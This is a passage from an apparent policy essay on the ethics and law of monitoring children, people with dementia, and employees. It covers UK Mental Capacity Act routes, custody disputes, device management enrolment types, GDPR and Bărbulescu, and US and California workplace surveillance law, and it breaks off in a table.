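Monitoring can also endanger a child who showed no sign of being at risk. A gay 15-year-old boy, for example, may have parents who would throw him out if they knew. Maier and her co-authors warn that monitoring dating apps could expose children like him. His messages, searches or visits to a youth group could also reveal his secret. A girl who has secretly left her family's religion faces a similar risk. The parents don't yet know the secret, so an assistant can't discover it by asking them, and raising the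 possibility might make them suspicious.

The safest protection is a tool that reveals less. A filter can block adult sites without sending the parents a list of what their son tried to visit, and an alert can be limited to threats and suicidal language. A 15-year-old on an adult dating app is in real danger from the adults there, but his parents can block such apps for any child of that age without reading his conversations.

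### One device, two homes

After a separation, a child's phone travels between two households. If it shares its location with her father, he can also see her mother's new address and when the two of them go out. Messages and photos may reveal who else was there. Some abusers in *A Stalker's Paradise* gave children devices to monitor the other parent, but a father with no history of abuse can end up monitoring his former wife by leaving the family app's settings unchanged.

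*Surveillance Disguised as Protection* cites an argument by Parsons and colleagues that each parent with custody should give informed consent, because monitoring the child can harm a parent who hasn't agreed to it. None of the apps in the comparison could ensure that both parents had consented. Some vendors said they needed only the consent of the device's owner, so a father who had bought the tablet as a present could meet that requirement without the other parent's agreement.

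Requiring both parents to agree would also cause problems. A mother who fears her former husband won't return their daughter has a good reason to want the girl's location during his weekends, but he could veto it. Much depends on what the requester would learn about the other adult. Confirming that a child has arrived at school reveals almost nothing about her mother, while a map of everywhere the child has slept reveals a great deal. Parents on reasonable terms can pause location sharing during each other's time with the child, or both receive the same information.

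American courts have faced this problem in disputes over recorded phone calls. In *Pollock v. Pollock* (1998), a mother had taped her teenage daughter's calls with the girl's father. A federal appeals court held that a parent may consent to recording on a child's behalf if the parent believes in good faith, and on objectively reasonable grounds, that it is necessary and in the child's best interests. A parent who only wants evidence for a custody hearing will also claim to meet this standard.

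### Parents' discretion and children's education

The case for leaving these decisions to parents is that they know things about their child that no company or assistant does, such as whether she panics when lost or has already met a stranger from the internet. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* counts such individual decisions among the benefits of parental controls, but also objects that children stay unprotected if their parents don't care or give in to pressure. Society therefore can't rely on parents alone, but that is no reason to take the decision away from attentive ones. Abusive parents are a better reason for limits, particularly on covert monitoring, which a protective parent seldom needs.

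The Centre for Internet & Society argues that teaching children to identify and report harm works better than monitoring them. It was criticizing SafeNet, a monitoring app that the Indian government was supporting in 2024 and that an association of internet providers wanted preloaded on phones and computers. The Centre also argues that one approach can't suit both a 5-year-old and a 17-year-old, which is clearly right. But it offers no test of its claim that education works better, and a 7-year-old needs protection before the lessons have had time to work.

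Some researchers have tried to combine the two. *Moving Beyond Parental Control toward Community-based Approaches to Adolescent Online Safety* (2025) describes an alternative to parental-control apps, built by researchers who had earlier examined 75 of them and judged many too restrictive and invasive. It lets parents and teenagers review each other's apps and permissions, and either can keep chosen apps private. When 19 pairs tried it in a laboratory, the teenagers showed little interest in their parents' security. A trial like this can't show whether anyone became safer.

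Nuffield Foundation's *The monitored generation* (2025) treats consent as the line between collaborative oversight and controlling surveillance. Consent works better as a test for a 17-year-old than for a 7-year-old, and even a 17-year-old may agree only because her parents pay for the phone. Asking is still useful, because other people will also ask to monitor her. RNZ's *Is location-sharing actually making teens less safe?* reports that location sharing is now the norm among dating teenagers, and that many find it hard to stop when the relationship goes bad. A mother could tell her 13-year-old daughter that the sharing is for the journey to school, agree on an end date, and let her switch it off herself then. This would give the girl experience of ending location sharing without being punished for it, before a boyfriend asks her to share her location.

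## Monitoring people with dementia and people under guardianship

A child usually needs less supervision each year, while a man with dementia needs more. But he is still an adult, and his daughter has never had authority over him. In England and Wales, being his next of kin, living nearby or hearing a doctor's diagnosis doesn't give her that authority. Whether she may track his location depends first on whether he can decide about it himself.

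### Capacity for one decision at a time

Decision-making capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which covers England and Wales, people must assume that an adult has capacity unless it is shown that they probably don't. An adult lacks capacity if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to do at least one of the following: understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision.

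To decide whether to wear a location pendant, the father would need to understand that his daughter could see where he is, that this might help her find him, and what could happen if he went without it. He doesn't need to understand the technology. Deciding whether she should manage his bank accounts involves more information and larger risks, so he may be able to make the first decision but not the second, even on the same morning.

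His ability to decide can also vary. Many people with dementia are more confused late in the day, and an infection can make them much worse for a week. He needs to be able to decide at the time the decision arises, and remembering the information only briefly may be enough. Before anyone treats him as unable to decide, they must take all practicable steps to help him, such as explaining in simple words or with pictures. A daughter who raises the subject only at nine at night, when he is exhausted, hasn't taken those steps.

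A dementia diagnosis shows that a person has an impairment, but neither the diagnosis nor an unwise choice shows that he can't decide for himself whether to be tracked. A man who has walked every evening for 50 years might prefer the risk of getting lost to having his daughter follow him on a map, and if he understands the risk, he is entitled to take it. So a requester who tells an assistant that her father has dementia has explained why he may need help, but not why she should make the decision for him.

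### Four routes to authority

If the father has capacity, he can simply agree to the monitoring, and he can change his mind later.

While the father has capacity, he can also sign a power of attorney, which authorises someone else to act for him. In England, the kind that continues after he loses capacity is a lasting power of attorney, and it gives no authority until the Office of the Public Guardian has registered it. One type covers personal welfare and another covers property and money. A welfare attorney may make a decision only when he can't make it himself, or when she reasonably believes he can't. Either type of attorney must act in his best interests and follow any restrictions he wrote into the document.

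If he never signed one and can no longer do so, the Court of Protection can make the decision itself or appoint a deputy, the English equivalent of a guardian. The court should keep a deputy's powers as narrow and short-lived as practicable. A deputy can't decide anything the person can decide for himself, and only the court can forbid a named person to have contact with him.

Most families use the fourth route, which requires no paperwork. Section 5 of the Act protects someone who carries out an act of care if she has taken reasonable steps to establish whether the person has capacity, and reasonably believes that he lacks it and that the act is in his best interests. According to the government's notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, this protection extends to claims for breach of confidence, which matters for anyone who collects information about another person. But it only protects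 the carer from liability, and doesn't oblige a bank or phone company to cooperate.

The Court of Appeal's *Re HB (Appointment of Personal Welfare Deputy)* (2026) shows how few families have a court order for welfare decisions. In 2025 the Office of the Public Guardian received more than 12,500 deputyship orders for property and money, and 174 for personal welfare. The court attributes the difference to section 5, which lets carers make many ordinary welfare decisions informally, while there is no equivalent for finances. An assistant that required a court order before discussing a door alarm would therefore turn away almost every family carer.

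The Act doesn't mention trackers, cameras or email accounts. Applied to them, its general rules come out roughly like this:

| Route | Location | Messages | Money | Indoor camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| His own consent | Yes, until he withdraws it | Whatever he agrees to share | Whatever access he and his bank agree | Yes, in his own home |
| Welfare attorney | If he can't decide and it is in his best interests | Only as far as a welfare decision requires | No | If nothing less intrusive would do |
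| Property attorney | No | Bills, bank letters and similar | Yes, with tight limits on gifts | No authority over his personal care |
| Deputy | If the court's order covers it | If the court's order covers it | Only with a property order | If the court's order covers it |
| Carer without papers | If the section 5 conditions hold | Hard to justify beyond a specific threat | Can pay for care from money he has to hand, but can't run his accounts | If the section 5 conditions hold and nothing less intrusive would do |

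Two limits apply to a carer without formal authority, even when she means well. If the father gave his son a welfare power of attorney and the son has decided against a camera, the daughter can't rely on section 5 to install one. A device that restricts movement also needs more justification than one that reports it. An alert that the front door has opened leaves the father free to go, but locking the door restrains him whether or not he tries to open it. His daughter must therefore reasonably believe that the lock is necessary to prevent harm, and the lock must be proportionate to the likelihood and seriousness of that harm.

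American law varies by state. Washington has adopted a version of a uniform guardianship act, which state legislatures can copy and amend. Washington State Legislature's *RCW 11.130.335* (2023) requires a guardian to tell the adult personally, in plain language, about the decision she is considering and to give substantial weight to his past and present preferences. She can't restrict whom he talks to or sees, apart from listed exceptions. The Revised Code of Washington's *Special limitations on guardian's power* (2022) also stops her from revoking a power of attorney he signed earlier. According to *Guardianship and the Right to Visitation, Communication, and Interaction* (2018), California gives every adult a similar right to receive mail, calls and electronic messages unless a court specifically orders otherwise.

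The law can treat private messages differently from other digital property. The Uniform Law Commission's *Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act* (2015) is a model law that lets people such as attorneys and guardians manage digital property much as they manage paper records and bank accounts. But Alabama Legislature's *HB14*, a bill to adopt it, would bar them from emails, texts and social media accounts unless the owner consented in a power of attorney or other record. A state law on PocketLaw's *Access to Electronic Communications* also requires the power of attorney to expressly grant access to message content. An American daughter who asks an assistant to forward her father's email may well be wrong to think her general power of attorney allows it.

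None of these documents gives anyone a parent's legal authority over an adult. HB, the man in the Court of Appeal case, is 22, autistic and non-verbal, with a severe learning disability. The court agreed that his parents, who had moved house twice to stay near him, should become his welfare deputies, but noted that they neither sought nor would receive the equivalent of parental responsibility.

### What carers are trying to do

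*Using Crowdsourcing Internet of Things Technology to Reduce Caregiver Worry* notes that people with dementia who get lost risk injury and death, that these risks grow the longer they are missing, and that such incidents often lead to a premature move into a nursing home. Fear of another incident also leads some carers to keep the person indoors. A tracker could therefore give the person more freedom, which is seldom true of a tracker on a wife's phone.

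When someone goes missing, families combine methods. The carers in *Experiences of family caregivers taking care getting lost of persons with dementia* used locators, relied on contact details the person carried, searched the person's usual places and finally called the police. Carers in *Dementia family carers' needs and wants for technological solutions* said ordinary phones were often no help because their relatives forgot to take them or couldn't operate them. One carer had considered a door alarm but never used it, for fear of frightening the person. Many suggested GPS devices, though none had tried one.

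The design of a locator determines how much it reveals. *Between empowerment, patronization, and surveillance* reports interviews with people with dementia and carers about two versions of a GPS bracelet. One would send the wearer's position to the carer constantly, and the other only when he left a set area. Interviewees thought a bracelet could make the wearer safer and more independent, but they also worried about patronising him and taking away his privacy. The second version seems clearly better for a man who walks to the same shop within the set area every day, because his daughter wouldn't be sent his position on a normal trip.

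Scams call for a different kind of monitoring. Call blocking, a low transfer limit and an alert for large payments would prevent more of the damage than reading all the father's messages, and would reveal less about his friends. His daughter may still be tempted to read everything, because a scammer would use phone, text or email to persuade him to transfer his savings. Some payment problems aren't scams, though. In the carers' interviews, one person with dementia regularly forgot to pay in shops, and the carer had to leave work to sort it out with the police.

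Medication and accounts need even less monitoring. A pill dispenser can report a missed dose and nothing else. If the father locks himself out of an account, his daughter can sit beside him while he resets the password, so she doesn't need to become the recovery contact.

### What the studies of devices found

Carers generally like location devices. *Supporting safe walking and managing missing incidents in dementia* reviewed 25 qualitative studies, 19 of which discussed technological devices. Most of those 19 reported that tracking helped prevent or respond to missing incidents, and carers described feeling less anxious. Interviews like these can show what carers value but not how often a device helped find someone sooner. Carers who gave up on a device may also be less likely to take part.

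Studies of location tracking have found little measurable benefit. *Telecaregiving for Dementia*, a review of technology for carers, covers ten such studies. In one, carers estimated that they spent less time searching, but nobody checked this by observation. Three used validated questionnaires on outcomes such as stress, quality of life and confidence in coping, and none found a statistically significant effect on carers. But a small study can easily miss a modest benefit, and a stress questionnaire is a poor test of a device that may matter on only two nights a year. To show that trackers reduce injuries or deaths, researchers would have to follow a very large number of families. *Feasibility and effects of using location‐tracking devices to individuals living with dementia* (Kim, Hwang and Hwang, 2025) also describes knowledge about effectiveness as limited.

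The best test of home technology was ATTILA, a randomised trial in 11 English council areas. Its protocol, *Does telecare prolong community living in dementia?*, set a target of recruiting 500 people with dementia or significant cognitive impairment and following them for 104 weeks. Everyone had a needs assessment, and one group then received the devices and response services the assessment recommended. *The impact of assistive technology on burden and psychological well‐being* explains that the comparison group could have only a basic smoke or carbon monoxide alarm, a key safe and a pendant alarm. The trial mainly tested whether the fuller package delayed a move into institutional care.

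In the ATTILA trial, assistive technology didn't significantly change how long people with dementia stayed out of a care home, and it didn't measurably ease the burden on carers. But the trial tested a mixture of devices chosen for each household, so the benefit of a useful door sensor could have been hidden by other devices that didn't help. The comparison group also had some technology, including an alarm that the person could press for help. The trial gives no reason to believe that filling a house with sensors keeps someone out of a care home, but we can learn little from it about whether a single alert on the front door would help a man who has already gone out at night.

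A tracker is worth trying as a backup for carers. Most carers in one of the studies in *Telecaregiving for Dementia* used GPS alongside supervision or locked doors. A tracker can't stop the person with dementia from stepping into traffic, and it can't help find them if its battery is flat or it has been left at home.

### When he agrees, forgets and objects

Suppose the father agrees on Monday to wear a pendant, after a good explanation. On Wednesday he finds it round his neck, asks who is spying on him and takes it off. By Friday he is wearing it again and seems content. His agreement on Monday was real, but his daughter can learn very little from it about what he wants on Wednesday. The reminders that protect a partner or a teenager from covert monitoring don't work well here either, because a message that his location is being shared may mean nothing to him or frighten him every time it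 appears.

The simplest improvement is to ask early, while someone with mild dementia can still write down whether he would accept a tracker, who could see his location, and what he would never want, such as a camera in the bedroom. Anyone deciding for him later must consider this statement along with his present wishes. Device developers quoted in *Supporting safe walking and managing missing incidents in dementia* say that introducing a device early also lets the person get used to it while he can still learn how it works.

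An advance agreement shouldn't settle everything. If the father agreed in writing to wear a tracking pendant and now tears it off in distress, his daughter has to weigh that agreement against his distress. For a tracker, the distress should usually matter more, since she can try a different device or a door alert. She would have a stronger reason to rely on the agreement if he had nearly died of cold the week before.

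She can also explain it each time, briefly and in the same words: "This helps me find you if you get lost." She should watch how he responds. A person who can't give legally valid consent may still assent, meaning he shows by words or behaviour that he is willing. He may take the pendant off once because the strap itches, but taking it off every day is an objection, whatever he said earlier.

The UK Supreme Court gave this kind of willingness more legal weight in 2026, although in a different setting. In *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland*, seven judges unanimously overruled the court's 2014 decision in *Cheshire West*. Under the old test, a person who couldn't consent to his care arrangements was deprived of his liberty if he was under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave. Legal safeguards then applied even if he seemed happy. Courts must now consider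 many factors together, including the purpose of the restrictions and whether the person objects. Someone who lacks capacity may still give "valid consent" to confinement if he has a basic awareness of his situation and can show that he accepts it. If there is serious doubt, nobody should infer consent.

The case was about confinement, so it doesn't authorise anyone to read a parent's email, but it is relevant to monitoring that forms part of a restrictive care plan. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West* reproduces a passage that lists electronic monitoring among the measures that carers may use in someone's interests but could also overuse, misuse or abuse. Loomes-Quinn (2026) observed a Court of Protection case in which the judge asked for an itemised list of restrictions, specifically including any CCTV.

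*UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), the official guidance on the ruling, is useful for a carer who isn't sure what a quiet parent wants. It warns that compliance doesn't automatically amount to consent, and tells professionals to watch for sedation, fear of consequences, perceived pressure and a wish not to be a burden. The last of these is easy to miss, for example when a father wears a pendant he hates because he is grateful to his daughter.

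The law on deprivation of liberty is still unsettled. Kitzinger (2026), in *Considering ‘deprivation of liberty’ in a family home setting after AGNI*, reports many hearings in which judges put off deciding whether someone's care deprives them of liberty, apparently hoping the law would become clearer. According to Mental Capacity Law and Policy (2026), one case on the new test is going straight to the Court of Appeal.

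### Deciding with him or for him

Disability-rights advocates object to guardianship itself. In 2014 the committee that oversees the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities called on governments to replace arrangements in which one person decides for another with supported decision-making. The person then makes his own decisions, with helpers he chooses to explain the options, work out what he wants and help him communicate it. The advocates argue that a guardian's "best interests" too often means what the guardian would prefer, and that a person who never makes decisions loses the ability to make them. For the father, this would mean spending an afternoon trying out devices with him before anyone considered choosing one for him.

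The usual reply is that helping someone decide does not always work. Someone with advanced dementia may express no preference about a door sensor however patiently his family asks, and someone else then has to decide. If the law treats that decision as his, the person who actually made it is harder to hold to account. A helper can also steer him. If only his daughter can interpret what he wants, she may present whatever suits her as his wish.

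I find the reply convincing for the late stages of dementia but weak for the early ones, when families are often in a hurry. The uniform guardianship act largely takes the same position. The American National Center on Elder Abuse explains that courts shouldn't impose guardianship if supported decision-making, services or technological assistance would meet the person's needs. A person with dementia who accepts a modest tracker may therefore avoid guardianship.

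Respecting what a person seems to want can also be dangerous. Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty* reports that three charities that took part in the Supreme Court case called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation". A person whose carers judge him to be content may now lose the independent checks that come with a formal deprivation of liberty, which matters most when he needs protection from those carers.

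### Carers who abuse

A meta-analysis of 52 studies in 28 countries, summarised in *The Depths of Elder Abuse*, estimated that 15.7 percent of older people living in the community had experienced abuse. Psychological abuse was the most common kind, at 11.6 percent, and 6.8 percent had suffered financial abuse. *Relative-to-resident abuse in Norwegian nursing homes* cites meta-analyses with results as high as 34.3 percent, so the estimate depends heavily on how researchers define and count abuse. All the estimates rely on people being able and willing to report abuse, which is a particular problem with dementia. *Prevalence of Elder Abuse and Neglect of Persons with Dementia* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 27 studies of 11,246 pairs of carers and the people they looked after, and describes people with dementia as at high risk.

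Relatives commit much of the abuse that comes to light. *Detecting Elder Abuse in an Italian Emergency Department* found 67 recorded cases over six years, and staff had noted the abuser's relationship to the victim in 64. Of those 64 abusers, 60 were family members, including 29 adult children and 23 spouses or partners. The sample is small and includes only abuse that hospital staff recognised. It also can't show what proportion of adult children are abusive, because it leaves out families without abuse.

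A Spanish survey comes closer to answering that question. According to *Unmasking Elder Abuse*, 4.6 percent of people caring for dependent older relatives or clients admitted mistreating them during the year. The figure was 5.7 percent among those caring for someone highly dependent. Only 1.5 percent of dependent older people said they had been victims. The true rate among carers is probably higher than 4.6 percent, because some would not admit it. Even so, most carers who ask for help with a tracker are probably not abusing anyone.

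The carers who admitted abuse were really providing care. A daughter can cook her father's meals, lose sleep over him and also hit him. The Italian hospital's records listed caregiver stress and financial disputes among the precipitating factors, and these can arise when a daughter has given up her job to look after her father. Another daughter may take good care of her father and quietly live off his pension. Monitoring would help either of them. A camera would show the first whether her father had told the district nurse about a bruise, and access to his email would let the second delete the bank's warnings. A carer can also present control as protection, as partners can, by screening his calls "to stop the scammers" until his own sister can't reach him.

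An assistant can't rule out abuse by establishing that the requester is a carer, because a carer can also be an abuser. An abusive carer might have real proof of a hospital appointment, a real photograph of the person's tablets or a detailed and accurate account of their bad nights.

Formal authority isn't proof of good conduct either, since some guardians use their court order to steal. In 2010 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported finding hundreds of allegations of abuse, neglect and exploitation by guardians in 45 states and the District of Columbia between 1990 and 2010. In 20 cases it examined closely, guardians had stolen or improperly obtained $5.4 million from 158 victims. The office chose those cases, so they don't show how common such guardians are.

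Courts also find out about problems late. In *Re HB*, the Court of Appeal described the Public Guardian's supervision of deputies as limited and largely reactive, because it depends on periodic visits and on annual reports that the deputies write themselves. Welfare orders last more than seven years on average, and many probably continue without anyone reassessing whether they are needed. A court order proves that a judge once considered the arrangement, but a photograph of one doesn't establish whether the order is still in force, whether it covers cameras or whether the person uploading it to an assistant is the deputy.

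### The daughter without papers

The daughter has no power of attorney and no court order, and her father's dementia is now moderate. After he gets lost at night for the second time, she asks an assistant to help her track his location, put a camera in his kitchen, forward his messages to her and add her phone number to his bank account.

Getting lost twice is a good reason to act. *Differences in assistive technology installed for people with dementia living at home* explains that professionals in the ATTILA trial generally rated the risk of wandering as moderate if incidents were occasional, and high if they were frequent or very serious. Someone who has got lost in pyjamas on two winter nights could be rated as high risk.

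She should first talk to him at the time of day when he is clearest, with the device on the table. If he understands what it does and agrees, she has his consent and should write down what he agreed to. If he can't follow the explanation even with help, section 5 can protect her, provided she has made a reasonable effort to find out what he can decide and honestly considers what he would want. She should ask his doctor, her brother and any paid carers. They may know that he goes out at night to look for his late wife, or because a new medicine keeps him awake, and either reason might lead to something more useful than a tracker.

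The least intrusive arrangement that fits the danger is probably an alert when the front door opens between eleven at night and six in the morning, plus a wearable locator that reports his position only when he leaves the neighbourhood. She doesn't need a history of his daytime walks. He can also carry a card with her number. If she lives an hour away, a neighbour with a key needs to receive the alert too, so that someone nearby can help him.

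The kitchen camera doesn't address the wandering she has described. If her father starts leaving the gas on, an automatic shut-off would deal with that without filming him. Forwarding his messages has even less to do with wandering. If scammers are writing to him, he and his daughter can block them or look through the suspicious messages together.

His diagnosis doesn't entitle her to take over his bank account. But moderate dementia doesn't automatically prevent him from signing a power of attorney. If he still has the capacity to sign one, arranging it is her most urgent task, because he may not have that capacity in six months. An independent person must certify that he understands the document and that nobody is pressuring him. If he has already lost that capacity, she can apply to become his deputy for property and money. Meanwhile, she may buy the locator with cash he has at home, because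 section 8 of the Act lets a carer pay for an act of care from money in the person's possession.

An assistant can help the daughter set up the door alert and the locator at once. It shouldn't insist on papers that the law doesn't require, because refusing her might leave her father lost in the cold. She may be lying about him, or telling the truth about his dementia while stealing from him. In either case, a night-time door alert would give her little that she could use against him, but forwarded messages and control of his bank account would give her a great deal, and she has no authority for either.

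Her father can't remember being told about the alert, so she should also tell people who can, such as her brother, her father's doctor and the neighbour, what she has installed and who sees the information. They can agree to review it together in a month. If her father keeps taking the locator off or becomes distressed, they should look for something he tolerates better. If he still objects and she believes he is in danger without it, she needs an assessment from the council's social services or, in a serious dispute, a decision by the Court of Protection.

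## Employers monitoring workers and managing devices

An employer's authority over a driver comes from a contract and from owning the phone he carries. The driver is an adult who makes his own decisions, so the employer needs a business reason to monitor him and can't rely on the best-interests reasoning that lets a daughter track her father.

Employers often have good reasons to monitor workers and manage their devices. A lost phone may hold the addresses and door codes of several hundred customers, and the firm needs to erase it before a thief reads them. A dispatcher can't send the nearest driver without knowing where the drivers are. A driver who crashes on an empty road may need someone to find him. Firms meet many of these needs through device management, which is software for configuring, restricting, locating or erasing an organisation's phones and computers.

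### From enrolment to removal

Management begins with enrolment, when a phone registers with the company's management service and receives a digital certificate that identifies it. Apple's *Intro to device management* explains that a company can have its own phones enrol automatically during setup. Otherwise the user decides whether to enrol. Automatic enrolment also makes an iPhone "supervised", Apple's term for the extra control organisations have over devices they own. Apple says an administrator must erase an iPhone already in use before supervising it.

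The service then sends the phone policies, which are settings it must follow. Google's *Full device management* lists dozens for Android. An administrator can require a passcode, install or remove apps remotely, disable the camera, stop the user from uninstalling anything and wipe the phone. A delivery firm might need only a few of these, such as a passcode, the delivery app, security updates and a remote wipe.

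Once a phone is enrolled, what the administrator can see depends on how it was enrolled. Google's *What is Android Device Policy?* distinguishes a fully managed phone, where the employer can view and manage apps and data throughout the device, from one with a work profile, a separate area that holds only work apps and their data. Apple's *Managing Devices and Corporate Data* (2022) describes User Enrollment, the equivalent of a work profile for a worker's own iPhone.

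| | Company Android, fully managed | Company iPhone, supervised | Worker's Android, work profile | Worker's iPhone, User Enrollment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Apps and data** | Whole phone | List of all apps, but no personal messages, email or browsing history | Work apps and data, plus details such as model and phone number | Work apps and accounts |
| **Location** | Depends on the settings and apps the employer chooses | Only in a lost mode that locks the phone and displays a notice | From work apps | None |
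| **Erasing** | Whole phone | Whole phone | Work profile | Work data |
| **Leaving management** | Employer can restrict factory resets | Employer can prevent it | Worker can delete the profile | Worker can leave at any time |

A company phone can also have a work profile. The employer then can't see the driver's personal apps or data but can still restrict how the driver uses the phone. According to Google's *What policies is my organization enforcing on my device?*, the employer can ban particular personal apps, disable the camera and block outgoing calls.

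Owning the phone does not guarantee the lighter arrangement. Workers can also enroll their own phones through Apple's Device Enrollment, which can let the company erase the whole device. A driver whose employer asks him to "add the work profile" should find out which method the company uses before he accepts.

Employers also have sources of information other than device management. 9to5Mac points out that a company may be able to learn a phone's location, and possibly see its text messages, through its account with the mobile carrier. Work email sits on the company's server, where an administrator may be able to read it. A delivery app can report a driver's route all day even if the phone's management software can't locate the phone, so the app matters more than the enrolment method for working out who can see where the driver is.

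When a worker removes an enrolment profile from his own iPhone, he also removes the profile's settings and managed apps, but he keeps his photographs. He has less protection on a company phone, because a remote wipe deletes anything personal he kept there. The firm should tell him this when it issues the phone.

### What a European employer must show

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires employers in the EU to have a lawful basis for monitoring workers, to tell them about it and to collect no more data than its purpose requires. The basis is usually the employer's "legitimate interests", which the employer must weigh against the workers' rights. If the monitoring is likely to create a high risk for workers, the employer must assess that risk in writing before the monitoring starts.

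The European Court of Human Rights set out how courts should weigh the two sides in *Bărbulescu v. Romania*. Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer, had opened a messaging account at his employer's request to answer customers. The company banned personal use of its equipment. For about a week in July 2007, it recorded his messages, including intimate ones to his fiancée. It then dismissed him, and the Romanian courts upheld the dismissal.

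The European Court of Human Rights found in its *Grand Chamber judgment in the case of Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017) that Romania had failed to protect Bărbulescu's private life and correspondence. The court accepted that his employer had a right to take measures to keep its business running smoothly, but found that the Romanian courts never established whether the company had warned him that it might monitor his communications. Out-Law News reports that a warning must come before the monitoring begins, and that Bărbulescu learned the company had read his messages only when it produced them at his disciplinary hearing. The ban on personal use didn't amount to such a warning. The court also said that an employer's instructions "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero".

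Woods (2017) lists the questions national courts must now ask. Did the employer give clear notice in advance? How far did the monitoring go, and did it cover the content of messages or only their flow? What justified it? Would something less intrusive have worked? What were the consequences for the employee, and what safeguards did the employee have?

The firm can easily notify the delivery drivers with a page that explains what the phone records, who looks at it and how long the firm keeps it. Dispatch is a legitimate purpose and justifies tracking live location during a shift, but not tracking a driver who has taken the phone home or keeping a year's history of his routes. If the firm also wants the history to settle disputes about late parcels, it needs to explain why a few weeks wouldn't be enough.

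Courts sometimes accept monitoring that a worker would object to. In *Florindo de Almeida Vasconcelos Gramaxo v. Portugal* (2022), a medical sales representative knew that his company car had a GPS device, which ran around the clock. His employer used it to show that he had misreported his mileage, and dismissed him. The European Court of Human Rights ruled by four votes to three that his right to private life had not been violated, partly because the Portuguese appeal court had relied only on the distances he drove, not on where he had been.

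Couriers who find work through an app should get more specific protection from the EU's Platform Work Directive. The directive bans platforms from monitoring workers' private conversations, tracking them off duty or predicting whether they will join a union, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026). It also gives workers a right to human review of significant automated decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*. Monitoring can also help establish a courier's employment status. Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains that authorities presume an employment relationship where the facts, including how the platform uses automated monitoring, show direction and control.

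Most of this isn't yet national law. The deadline was 2 December 2026, and 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), a Hungarian news report, found that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had met it. Several others had adopted parts of the directive. A courier elsewhere generally can't enforce an EU directive directly against a private company, so for now he has to rely on the GDPR and existing national law. The directive may not cover an ordinary delivery firm with employed drivers.

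Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions at work from biometric data, such as a face or voice, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act doesn't count fatigue as an emotion, so a camera in the cab may warn a driver who is falling asleep, but the employer may not use it to score how cheerful he looks. The ban doesn't cover software that judges mood only from the wording of messages, because text isn't biometric data. However, the Platform Work Directive forbids digital labour platforms to process any data about a worker's emotional or psychological state.

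### The American patchwork

No general federal law in the United States requires that workplace monitoring be necessary. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 prohibits intercepting communications, but an employer may intercept them if one party consents, and another exception covers certain equipment used in the ordinary course of business. The Act also lets the provider of an email service, often the employer, read what is stored on its own system. Its definition of electronic communications excludes signals from tracking devices, so it gives little protection to a driver who objects to GPS tracking.

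The exceptions have limits. In *Watkins v. L.M. Berry & Co.* (1983), a company had told its sales staff it would monitor their sales calls, and then listened to a personal one. A federal appeals court held that agreeing to have sales calls monitored didn't mean agreeing to have personal calls monitored too. A supervisor could listen only for as long as it took to find out what kind of call it was.

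Some states also require employers to tell workers about monitoring. New York requires private employers that monitor email, internet use or phone calls to give each new employee written notice and obtain an acknowledgement. Connecticut and Delaware have similar laws. An employer can comply with these laws and still monitor far more than it needs to.

California has gone further on a few practices. The National Law Review's *California Governor Signs 3 Bills Targeting AI and Workplace Surveillance* describes bills that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. AB 1883 bans AI monitoring tools that infer employees' emotions or collect data from their nervous systems. AB 1331 prohibits surveillance in workplace bathrooms, with limited exceptions. SB 947 stops employers from disciplining or dismissing anyone based solely on an automated system's output. As of early December, none of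 the bills has taken effect. AB 1883 and AB 1331 start in January 2027 and SB 947 in July, with fines of up to $500 per violation.

Lawyers already disagree about enforcement. That article concludes that employees can't sue directly under AB 1883, though they could bring a claim on the state's behalf. The National Law Review's *Four New California Laws Reshape the Rules for Workplace AI* (2026) concludes that employees can sue directly. According to the second article, Newsom vetoed an earlier version of SB 947 in 2025 over its broad notification duties, and the new law requires notice to the worker only after the decision.

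*The Boss Is Watching. Now The Law Is Watching The Boss* (2026), an article by the American law firm Dickinson Wright, calls the California package the first comprehensive regulation of AI-powered employee monitoring. "Comprehensive" seems generous, since the package bans certain practices but leaves most ordinary location tracking and screen recording alone. The article's more useful point for employers is that, because there is so little federal law, a company with staff in several states has to follow different rules in each.

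### A signature from someone who needs the job

Employers often answer objections to monitoring by producing a form the worker signed. The form shows that he received notice, which matters legally, but it is very weak evidence that he was willing. If refusing means losing the job, drivers who hate the tracking will sign along with those who welcome it.

European regulators are wary of relying on workers' consent to monitoring. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's data protection regulators, considers it unlikely that employees could freely refuse an employer's request to monitor them. In 2024 Britain's regulator ordered Serco Leisure to stop using facial recognition and fingerprint scans to check the attendance of more than 2,000 staff at 38 leisure centres. The company hadn't offered a clear alternative, such as an identity card, and the regulator thought staff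 were unlikely to feel able to refuse.

Workers can sometimes consent freely to monitoring. German law recognises that consent may be voluntary when the worker gains something or shares the employer's aim. A driver has a real choice if he can use either a company phone or a work profile on his own phone and gets the same shifts either way. An agreement with a union or works council is also better evidence of free consent than a hundred individual signatures, because the negotiators could refuse without each risking a job.

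An assistant would learn more by asking the employer what happens to a driver who declines than by asking whether the drivers agreed. The employer could lie in answer to either question, but many honest managers will never have thought about what happens to drivers who decline, and may offer them an alternative once they do.

### Performance, stress and trust

Employers who monitor workers for productivity have little evidence that it works. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2022) combined 94 samples with 23,461 participants and found no evidence that monitoring improved performance. Monitoring increased stress whatever form it took, although workers had better attitudes towards monitoring that was transparent and less invasive.

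Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined 70 samples in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance, and counterproductive work behavior* and got similar results:

| Outcome | Correlation with monitoring |
|---|---|
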